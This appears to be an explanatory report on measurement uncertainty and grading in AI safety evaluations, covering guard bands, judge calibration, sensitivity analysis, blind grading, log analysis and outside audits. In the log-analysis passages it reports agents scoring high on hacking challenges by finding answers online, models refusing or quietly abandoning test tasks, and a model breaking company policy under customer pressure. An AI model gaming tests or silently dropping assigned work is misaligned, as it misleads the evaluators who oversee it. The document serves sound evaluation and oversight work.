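The first term in the brackets sets the 5% risk of a false pass, and the second sets the 80% chance of success. The 0.01 is the distance between the model's true rate and the limit. A model with a true rate of 46% is four times as far from the limit and needs only about 960 questions.

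These calculations depend on what the limit refers to. If xAI meant the dishonesty rate on exactly these 1,000 questions, there is no sampling error, because the test includes every question that counts. The only remaining sources of error are grading mistakes and variation between runs.

Suppose the model answers most questions the same way every time, but on 200 of them it is equally likely to lie or not. The standard uncertainty between runs is then 0.7 points and the acceptance value is 48.8%, so a result of 49% is still inconclusive. If only 100 questions are unpredictable, the acceptance value rises to 49.2% and the model passes. If the evaluator ran each question five times and averaged the results, the model would pass in both cases.

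### Calibrating an imperfect judge

The guard bands so far assume perfect grading. Feng and colleagues designed a test that also allows for a judge's mistakes. It starts from the assumption that the model is unsafe and passes it only if the evidence is strong enough to reject that assumption. The procedure has five steps:

1. People label a small sample of the model's replies as harmful or harmless.
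2. The judge labels the same replies, which gives estimates of its detection rate and false-alarm rate.
3. The tester uses the judge-error formula to convert the limit on the true rate into a limit on the share of replies that the judge flags.
4. The tester subtracts a guard band.
5. The judge labels a much larger set of replies, and the model passes if the share it flags is below the resulting value.

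Write L for the limit, d for the detection rate and f for the false-alarm rate. The converted limit, c, is:

c = f + (d − f) × L

If the judge labels N replies, and the human-labelled sample contains n₁ harmful and n₀ harmless ones, the guard band is:

z × √[c(1 − c)/N + L² × d(1 − d)/n₁ + (1 − L)² × f(1 − f)/n₀]

The three terms cover random error in the large set, in the detection rate and in the false-alarm rate.

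Suppose the limit is 5%, the estimated detection rate is 0.90 and the estimated false-alarm rate is 0.02. The converted limit is 0.02 + (0.90 − 0.02) × 0.05, or 6.4%, which is higher than 5% because the judge also flags some harmless replies. The table shows the effect of the guard band when the judge labels 10,000 replies and 5% of the human-labelled ones are harmful.

| Human-labelled replies | Share the judge may flag | Equivalent true rate |
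|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4.6% | 2.9% |
| 1,000 | 5.5% | 4.0% |
| Unlimited | 6.0% | 4.5% |

The number of human labels is the main limit on the acceptance value. With 1,000 human labels, letting the judge label an unlimited number of replies would raise the acceptance value only from 5.5% to 5.6%. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate.

The tester could also ignore the judge and apply an ordinary guard band to the 1,000 human labels. The acceptance value would be 3.9%, almost the same as the 4.0% with the judge. Feng and colleagues derived a condition for when a judge is worth using. For a model with a true rate of 4% and a judge that catches 90% of harmful replies, the judge helps if its false-alarm rate is 2% but weakens the test if the rate is 3%. The *SARSteer* judge, with a false-alarm rate of 13.7%, would be far worse than no judge.

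Feng and colleagues tested the method on simulated data and three real datasets: toxic comments, hate speech and a language model's replies to sensitive prompts. False passes stayed within the 5% target. With a good judge, the method passed safe models considerably more often than human labels alone, but it could do worse with a poor judge. A rival method, prediction-powered inference, typically passed more safe models, but it doesn't estimate the judge's two error rates separately, so the tester learns less about what is wrong with the judge. Both methods performed worse than an ideal test in which the tester knows the judge's error rates exactly.

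Feng and colleagues describe the risk of a false pass as strictly controlled at the chosen level, such as 5%, but their theorem limits it to that level plus a remainder that shrinks as the samples grow. They warn that the approximation may be poor when the labelled sample is very small or failures are rare, and failures are rare in most safety tests. In the main simulation, the limit on the rate of harmful replies was 25% and people labelled 100 replies. If that limit were 5%, a sample of the same size from a model at the limit would contain only about five harmful replies.

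A small sample can make the guard band too narrow. A judge that catches 70% of harmful replies will catch all five in a sample of five about 17% of the time. The estimated detection rate d is then 100%, so d(1 − d) is zero and the guard band includes no allowance for error in that estimate. As a result, the acceptance value is set too high.

The method solves the earlier problem of a judge's error rates changing from one model to the next, because the human-labelled replies come from the model under test. But it assumes the human labels are correct. If the labellers were lenient about half-refusals, the calibration would reproduce their leniency. Feng and colleagues recognise that people often disagree on safety judgements and leave this problem to future work. They also warn against using the same labelled replies to choose the judge and to calibrate it, since this makes false passes more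 likely.

UKAS describes a simpler approach for tests that depend on a person's judgement. In its example, a laboratory may report how a sample smells only if the examiner is at least 99.5% reliable in a daily proficiency test. A similar rule for AI judges would need separate minimums for harmful and harmless replies. If 4% of replies are harmful, a judge could agree with people on 99.5% of all replies and still miss an eighth of the harmful ones.

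### What belongs in the uncertainty of an AI score

Under BSI's guidelines, every source of variation in a result, including sampling, is part of its uncertainty. An AI score has at least four such sources.

| Source | Why the score could have been different | What reduces the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | The test includes only some of the possible prompts | More prompts |
| Runs | The model can reply differently to the same prompt | More runs of each prompt |
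| Judge | The tester only estimates its error rates | More human labels |
| Computing setup | Memory or time limits can stop the model | A fixed, published setup |

If the sources are independent, the tester adds the squares of their standard uncertainties and takes the square root:

u = √(u₁² + u₂² + u₃² + u₄²)

Reducing one source of error doesn't reduce the others. Suppose a developer runs each of its 200 prompts ten times. If the model always treats a given prompt the same way, the extra 1,800 replies add no information about prompts outside the test. If the developer treated all 2,000 replies as independent, it would make the guard band about three times too narrow.

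The computing setup matters most for agents, which install software and run programs during the test. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment with Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark with recommended amounts of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic ran the same Claude model on the same tasks under six setups, from strict enforcement of those amounts to no cap. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no cap than under strict enforcement.

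This was partly because the strict setup shut down any task that exceeded its resource allowance, even for a moment. Such infrastructure errors affected 5.8% of tasks under strict enforcement, 2.1% with three times the recommended resources and 0.5% with no cap. The success rate hardly changed up to three times the recommended resources, because most of the interrupted attempts would have failed anyway. Beyond that, it rose by almost 4 percentage points while errors fell by only 1.6, so the extra resources were helping the model solve tasks it couldn't before. On one statistics task, some models began by installing a large set of standard software, which used up the memory under tight limits before they had written any code.

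In a similar experiment on 227 SWE-bench problems, five times the memory raised scores by only 1.54 points. Anthropic also noticed that success rates varied with the time of day, perhaps because of network traffic, but didn't measure this. It recommends scepticism about differences under 3 points between models until testers have documented and matched their setups.

In a test for a dangerous ability, a strict setup could make a model look safer than it is. Suppose the limit is "less than 50%" of 400 hacking tasks. The uncertainty from the choice of tasks is 2.5 points, which gives an acceptance value of 45.9%. If the setup could also shift the score by anything up to 3 points in either direction, with all shifts equally likely, that adds an uncertainty of 1.7 points. The combined uncertainty is 3.0 points, which lowers the acceptance value to 45.0%. A score of 45.5% therefore passes if the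 developer counts only the uncertainty from the tasks, but is inconclusive if the developer also counts the uncertainty from the setup.

More tasks wouldn't remove the uncertainty from the setup. Even with 10,000 tasks, the guard band would still be about 3 points wide.

A guard band is also the wrong remedy when the tester knows the direction of an error. OIML assumes that testers have corrected for every significant bias they recognise before they calculate the uncertainty. If a developer knows its memory cap is stopping the model, it should raise the cap and run the test again.

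### The safety margin in the EU code of practice

Developers that sign the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* commit to defining measurable levels of risk and to including a safety margin when they decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. The chapter is part of a code of practice for all developers of general-purpose AI models, but it applies only to those with the most advanced models. The Commission describes the code as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act.

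The margin has to be "appropriate" for the risk and take account of three kinds of uncertainty:

- The model may become more capable after the assessment.
- The tests may have failed to bring out everything the model can do, or similar assessments may have been inaccurate in the past.
- People may get around the safeguards or switch them off.

This margin covers more than a laboratory's guard band, which allows only for measurement error. A model that scores 2% today could become more dangerous next month when someone gives it better tools, and testing it on more prompts today would not reveal that. But the wider scope makes the margin hard to calculate, and the chapter gives no figure or formula, so two developers with the same test result could choose very different margins and both call them appropriate.

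The chapter requires developers to tell the EU's AI Office the details of their margins and why they consider the risks acceptable. An official can therefore ask why a margin is 1 point rather than 5, although the public may not see the answer.

A related rule lets a developer skip some of the required work if a new model is no more dangerous than an older one that the chapter treats as safe. The new model must score no higher than the old one on relevant benchmarks, "within a negligible margin of error". The developer can also disregard small increases in capability that don't materially increase the risk. Both provisions favour the developer in close cases. To offset this, the chapter requires a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement error, but again doesn't specify its width.

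### The cost of a guard band

OIML points out that a guard band reduces one kind of wrong verdict only by increasing the other. Suppose developers test 100 models with 200 prompts each. Eighty of the models are safe, with a true answer rate of 2%, and 20 are unsafe, with a rate of 6%. Under simple acceptance, about 79 of the safe models and five of the unsafe ones pass. Under guarded acceptance, almost certainly none of the unsafe models pass, but only about 50 of the safe ones do, which is about 29 fewer.

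Running more prompts reduces this problem. With 2,000 prompts, the acceptance value rises to about 4.2%, and almost all the models in this example get the right verdict. A guard band therefore gives developers a reason to build more precise tests, which have a wider range of passing scores. Simple acceptance gives them much less reason to do so, because a model just over the limit is more likely to pass a small test than a large one.

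According to ILAC, the people who write test standards sometimes already allow for typical measurement error when they set a limit, in which case a guard band would count the same error twice. A developer that set its limit at 5% because it considered anything up to 8% safe could argue on these grounds that it needs no guard band, but only if it had explained the choice when it published the limit.

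A guard band moves the pass/fail threshold, but a grader can still decide a close case. With 200 prompts, the verdict changes between four and five harmful replies instead of between nine and ten. The consequences are less serious, because most models near the new threshold are well within the real limit. If a grader excuses one harmful reply, the chance of a false pass for a model with a true rate of 6% rises from 23% to 34% under simple acceptance, but only from 0.6% to 1.8% under guarded acceptance.

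The band also gives some protection against a grader who is lenient throughout the test. If the grader excuses a third of all harmful replies, the model with a true rate of 6% scores like one with a rate of 4%, and passes 72% of the time under simple acceptance and 10% under guarded acceptance. The 10% risk is twice the 5% limit the band was meant to set, because the calculation covered only random error.

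The most serious weakness is that someone has to estimate the uncertainty. In the MASK example, a score of 49% was inconclusive or a pass depending on whether the questions were treated as a sample and how many of them the model answered unpredictably. The developer also chooses how much risk to tolerate and which sources of error to include. Each choice is defensible, but together they can move the acceptance value by more than a lenient grader could. These choices are harder for outsiders to notice, because a dispute about a standard deviation attracts less attention than one about whether a reply explains how to make a weapon.

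In ordinary testing, the customer can object to a decision rule chosen for convenience. ILAC expects the laboratory and the customer to agree on the rule before any measurement, and notes that whoever receives the verdict bears the risk that it is wrong. An AI developer that tests its own model is both laboratory and customer, but much of the risk of a false pass falls on the public, who have no say in the rule.

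One way to limit this discretion is to give every evaluator the same guard band. According to ILAC, the World Anti-Doping Agency does this for its laboratories, basing the band on the largest uncertainty it accepts from any of them, so no laboratory can change a verdict by revising its own uncertainty estimate. The agency usually derives that maximum from rounds of testing involving many laboratories. An AI regulator could derive one similarly by having several groups run the same test on the same model and measuring how much their scores differ.

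## Checking the grading: sensitivity tests, blind regrading and rules fixed in advance

A guard band allows for random error, but a verdict can also depend on choices about grading, rounding and excluding results. In a sensitivity test, the tester lists the defensible options for each choice, recalculates the result under every combination, and reports how many combinations pass.

### Twelve verdicts from one test

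Suppose a model takes the 200-prompt test, with its limit of "less than 5%", and returns 20 blank replies. The tester can count the blanks as refusals and divide by 200, or leave them out and divide by 180. The tester can also compare the unrounded rate with the limit, or first round it to the nearest whole percent, with halves rounded up. The three available judges flag eight, nine and eleven replies as harmful.

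| Judge | 200 replies, unrounded | 200 replies, rounded | 180 replies, unrounded | 180 replies, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (8 flagged) | 4.0%, pass | 4%, pass | 4.4%, pass | 4%, pass |
| B (9 flagged) | 4.5%, pass | 5%, fail | 5.0%, fail | 5%, fail |
| C (11 flagged) | 5.5%, fail | 6%, fail | 6.1%, fail | 6%, fail |

Five of the twelve combinations pass. A developer that reported only judge B's 4.5% would be telling the truth, but readers wouldn't know that judge B's other three results fail.

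The choice of judge matters most here. The model always passes with judge A and always fails with judge C, so rounding and blank replies affect the verdict only with judge B. The tester should therefore spend any extra time on the replies that the judges scored differently.

The share of passes depends on which options the tester lists, so five passes out of twelve doesn't mean a 42% chance that the model is safe. Adding a fourth judge that was nearly a copy of judge A and flagged seven replies would turn five passes out of twelve into nine out of sixteen. Readers can spot this kind of padding if the tester publishes the whole table with a reason for each option.

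Outsiders can run part of a sensitivity test if a developer discloses its exclusions. SpaceXAI tested Grok 4.6 and several rivals on 29 tasks based on its engineers' daily work. GPT-5.6 Sol refused two tasks, which SpaceXAI excluded in reporting Sol's score of 52.1%. Counting the refusals as zeros would lower the score to 48.5% without changing Sol's rank.

### Multiverse analysis

Steegen et al. (2016) proposed this method for psychology in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*. Their example was a published pair of studies reporting that women's religious and political attitudes change with fertility over the menstrual cycle, in opposite directions for single women and women in relationships.

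The original researchers had made five debatable choices, such as which days of the cycle counted as fertile, who counted as single and whether to exclude women with irregular cycles. In the first study, of 275 women, the options could be combined in 180 ways, and Steegen et al. dropped 60 of these as inconsistent. The original result on religiosity had a p-value of 0.012, below the usual 0.05 cutoff for statistical significance. Only seven of the remaining 120 combinations (6%) gave a p-value below 0.05, close to the 5% expected on average if fertility had no effect.

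The second study, of 502 women, had less clear results. For four of its five outcomes, roughly half of the 210 combinations were significant. Much of the variation came from one ambiguous answer on the questionnaire, "dating or involved with only one partner", which could describe a single woman or a woman in a relationship. A clearer question would have reduced the 120 combinations in the first study to 40. A rule for scoring half-refusals similarly reduces the number of ways to grade a safety test.

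Critics can make almost any result look fragile by including silly options. To avoid this, Steegen et al. took their alternatives, where possible, from other papers by the original researchers. A critic of an AI developer could similarly use the grading rules the developer applied to its earlier models.

Steegen et al. varied only the choices that researchers make after collecting their data. Short et al. (2026), in a guide to the method, point out that researchers also make choices while collecting it. In an AI test, these include how many times to try each prompt and which jailbreaks to use. A tester can't vary these choices using saved replies and has to run the model again.

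### Why checking only the failures biases the result

A sensitivity test uses the judges' scores as they are. People can correct those scores by reading the replies, but correcting only one kind of mistake can make the result worse.

Suppose a judge flags 11 of 200 replies as violations, a rate of 5.5%, and the model fails. The developer asks experts to review the 11, and they clear three as harmless. That leaves eight, or 4%, and the model passes. But nobody has reviewed the other 189 replies. If 2% of those are violations that the judge missed, there are about four more, and the true rate is about 6%. The judge's original 5.5% was closer to the true rate than the reviewed 4%, because its false alarms roughly offset its missed violations.

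This happens even if the experts never make a mistake. If they remove every false alarm and check nothing else, then on average:

reviewed rate = true rate × detection rate

In this example, the judge caught eight of about twelve violations, or two-thirds. At that detection rate, a model with a true rate of 7% would have an average reviewed rate of 4.7%, which is within the limit.

The remedy is to review a random sample of both the flagged and the unflagged replies. In a test of 200 replies, the experts can simply read them all. In a test of 10,000 replies with 550 flagged, they might read 200 of each kind. If they confirm 146 of the flagged replies and find four violations among the unflagged ones, the estimated number of violations is:

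550 × 146/200 + 9,450 × 4/200 ≈ 590, or 5.9%

The review adds a margin of error of about 1.9 percentage points. Nearly all of it comes from the unflagged replies, because each one the experts read represents 47 others. Reading 1,000 unflagged replies instead of 200 would cut the margin to 0.9 points. The experts should therefore spend most of their time on replies that the judge rated harmless, even though the flagged ones look more urgent.

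### Blind and double grading

A reviewer who knows that the model has 11 flags and can pass with nine can tell that clearing two replies will change the verdict. In a blind review, the tester prevents this by mixing flagged and unflagged replies in random order and hiding the judge's scores, the running total and the model's name.

Testers can also decide blind which runs to exclude. Steegen et al. describe blind analysis, in which researchers settle their methods while the labels are temporarily removed from the data. A tester could similarly read a log with the final score removed to decide whether a server fault had spoiled the run, although the log may still reveal how the run ended.

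In double grading, two people score each reply separately, and a third decides when they disagree. If each of the three has an 80% chance of scoring a difficult reply correctly, and their mistakes are independent, the final score is correct about 90% of the time. Double grading does not correct any leniency that all three share.

Overall agreement between the two main graders can be high even if they disagree on most of the replies that matter, as in this invented test:

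| Replies | Both flag | Only one flags | Neither flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 clear cases | 4 | 0 | 176 |
| 20 borderline cases | 3 | 10 | 7 |

The graders agree on 190 of 200 replies, or 95%, but on only half of the borderline ones. Cohen's kappa measures agreement after correcting for chance. If each grader flags 12 replies in total, kappa is 0.56 for the whole test and about zero for the borderline replies.

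Seven replies count as harmful before the third grader starts, and the final result could be anywhere from 3.5% to 8.5%, depending on how the third grader judges the other ten disputed replies. The model passes only if the third grader calls at most two of those ten harmful. The third grader should therefore be blind too, and the tester should report how many replies the third grader decided.

Kappa also doesn't show the direction of a disagreement. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, compared four reviews that looked for faulty tasks among the same 50 customer-service tasks. Their own manual review found 25. The table compares the other three with it, using kappas calculated from the published counts.

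| Reviewer | Agreement | Kappa | Extra tasks flagged | Tasks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A team at Amazon | 82% | 0.64 | 4 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 0.60 | 9 | 1 |
| GPT-5 | 72% | 0.44 | 12 | 2 |

The Amazon team and Sonnet 4.5 have similar kappas. But the Amazon team's disagreements almost cancel out, giving a total of 24 faulty tasks, while nearly all of Sonnet's disagreements are extra flags, which bring its total to 33. When a result is close to a limit, the tester needs to know which direction the disagreements go as well as how many there are.

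### Reading the logs

The 50 tasks come from τ-Bench Airline, which tests whether an AI agent can serve an airline's customers while following company policy. Kirgis and colleagues use them to argue that a tester should not trust a pass or a fail without log analysis, the systematic study of records of what an agent was given, what it did and what it submitted.

Of the 25 faulty tasks, nine conflicted with the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions and eight had database or grading errors. When Kirgis and colleagues removed all 25, the average pass^5 of 13 models rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. Pass^5 is the share of tasks on which a model succeeds in all five attempts.

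The paper attributes the increase to capability that the faulty tasks had hidden. But for the average to rise that much, the models must have averaged only 1.6% on the removed tasks. Removing 25 tasks that models almost never consistently pass would double the average whether the tasks were faulty or just hard. The case for removing them therefore depends on the evidence that each one is faulty, which the paper lists.

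The search for faults was also partly one-sided. The LLM judges had instructions to look for faults only in failed runs, so they could have missed a task whose only fault was accepting wrong answers. Removing whole tasks is still fairer than changing their failures to passes, because it also removes any undeserved passes.

Kirgis and colleagues also collected cases from other evaluators. A scoring bug in HCAST, a set of software tasks used by METR, caused a 16% underestimate of Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance, similar to the effect of the CORE-Bench grading errors. AISI researchers found that models had refused some hacking tasks or quietly stopped working on them, which the test counted as failure. Other agents scored too high on hacking challenges because they found the answers in online blogs.

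Reading logs can also reveal risks that the score doesn't measure. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had roughly the same pass^5 on the airline test, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to break company policy under pressure from a persistent customer.

One objection is that nobody can read thousands of long logs, so testers will use LLM judges and reintroduce the errors they wanted to find. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one behaviour in a finished log is much easier than carrying out the task. Their results support this only partly. GPT-5 found 23 of the 25 faulty tasks, but it also flagged 12 that the human reviewers considered sound. It is therefore accurate enough to choose which tasks people should check, but people should still decide which ones to exclude.

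*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) recommends deciding on the purpose of the analysis before starting, and gives the example of a quality check on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges. Kirgis and colleagues add that people should check the judge's labels on logs that nobody used to write its instructions. They also want each log to include what the grader saw, the rule it applied and its decision, because an auditor would need all three to regrade the test.

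### What to settle before seeing the results

Blind graders still need to know which rule to apply. The table lists the main choices a developer should settle before the test, with possible answers for the 200-prompt example.

| Choice | A rule written beforehand |
|---|---|
| Limit | Fewer than 10 of 200 prompts answered |
| Rounding | None, since the limit is a count |
| Partial credit | A reply that gives any listed dangerous step counts as answered |
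| Exclusions | Only runs with a server fault in the log, each replaced by a new run |
| Judge | A named model version, with its prompt and cutoff |
| Disagreements | A third grader decides without seeing the first two scores |
| Faulty grader | Fix the fault, regrade every reply and publish both results |

The developer can also test the grader in advance. Anthropic advises writing a reference solution for each task, a working answer that should pass every grader. To check a safety grader, the developer needs some clearly harmful replies, some clearly harmless ones, and a few half-refusals, which are the hardest to score.

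Fixing the rule in advance prevents a developer from choosing it to suit the result. But Steegen et al. point out that an arbitrary choice is no less arbitrary for being made early, and that a single result doesn't show what the alternatives would have given. A developer should therefore use the rule it fixed in advance for the official verdict, and run a sensitivity test to show how easily that verdict could have been different.

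No developer can foresee every grading fault. If CORE-Bench's rules could not have been changed, its grader would still be rejecting correct answers. A developer can handle unforeseen faults with a correction procedure, as long as the person who confirms the fault doesn't know how the correction would affect the verdict. The developer should then apply the correction to passes as well as fails.

A change to the grading rule itself also breaks the comparison with earlier models. To restore it, the developer can score an old and a new model under both rules. With invented dishonesty rates, the result might look like this:

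| Model | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 49% | 30% |
| New model | 25% | 5% |

The rate falls 44 points, from 49% for the old model under the old rule to 5% for the new model under the new rule. Changing the rule accounts for 19 of those points, and the difference between the models under the new rule accounts for the other 25. A developer that published only the 49% and the 5% would make the whole drop look like an improvement in the model's honesty.

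The developer can also use the table to reset the limit. If the old limit was 50%, the old model was just within it. A new limit of about 31% would be roughly as strict, while keeping 50% would be much looser.

SpaceXAI left out the scores under the old rule for Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6. A developer that does this can add the scores later only if it has kept the models' replies and can still run the old judge.

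### Outside audits in late 2026

School grading in New York and pollution audits in Gujarat became more accurate after people with no stake in the results marked the students' papers or rechecked the pollution readings. By November 2026, AI developers faced three new forms of outside checking, two of them voluntary.

Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company, have the closest access. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had access to its internal tools and systems broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. The access excludes customer data, legally privileged information and details of the models' architecture. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reported that Anthropic can require narrow redactions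 but can't veto METR's findings, and that METR can publicly challenge a redaction.

METR had already criticised Anthropic in May, when it reviewed part of the company's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). METR objected especially to Anthropic's use of a staff survey, partly because of the survey's sample size and the framing of its questions. An outsider can dispute what the evidence means, as METR did here, without regrading any answers.

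Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity group reviewing a chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Accenture, which Anthropic named as its first embedded evaluator, already runs a joint business group with it, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (Tom's Guide). OpenAI has also promised to embed outside assessors, but in October it was still finalising contracts with them, according to *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (Formosa Deportiva).

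Illinois has the only US law that requires independent audits of AI developers, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). The annual audits start on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as checks of whether a developer complies with the law and has adequate internal controls for doing so. An auditor could therefore confirm that a developer followed its published procedure without judging whether the grader scored a particular reply correctly.

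The auditor must receive all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, which could include the scores of individual replies. But the developer may restrict note-taking and copying, according to another law firm, Latham & Watkins. The auditor might then have to run any sensitivity test on the developer's premises. The developer can't make the auditor's payment depend on the result. It must keep the unredacted report while it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards, but no state body has an explicit right to see it.

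The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September, is weaker still. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a voluntary, single-page document. Each company agrees to have an outside auditor or evaluator assess whether its safety controls and monitoring work as intended. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord doesn't name a common auditor or a testing method and leaves the companies to develop standards together.

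None of the three is known to guarantee auditors item-level scores (the score each grader gave each reply). METR's access is the most likely to include them in practice, because a risk assessment team could normally see them. The Illinois law may allow an auditor to demand them, and the accord lets each company decide whether to share them.

Item-level scores could be published without revealing any harmful replies. For the test with three judges, 200 numbered rows showing which replies were blank and which ones each judge flagged would be enough to reproduce all twelve verdicts. An auditor who wanted to try a fourth judge would also need the replies. For material like that, Kirgis and colleagues suggest removing identifying details and giving access only to independent evaluators.
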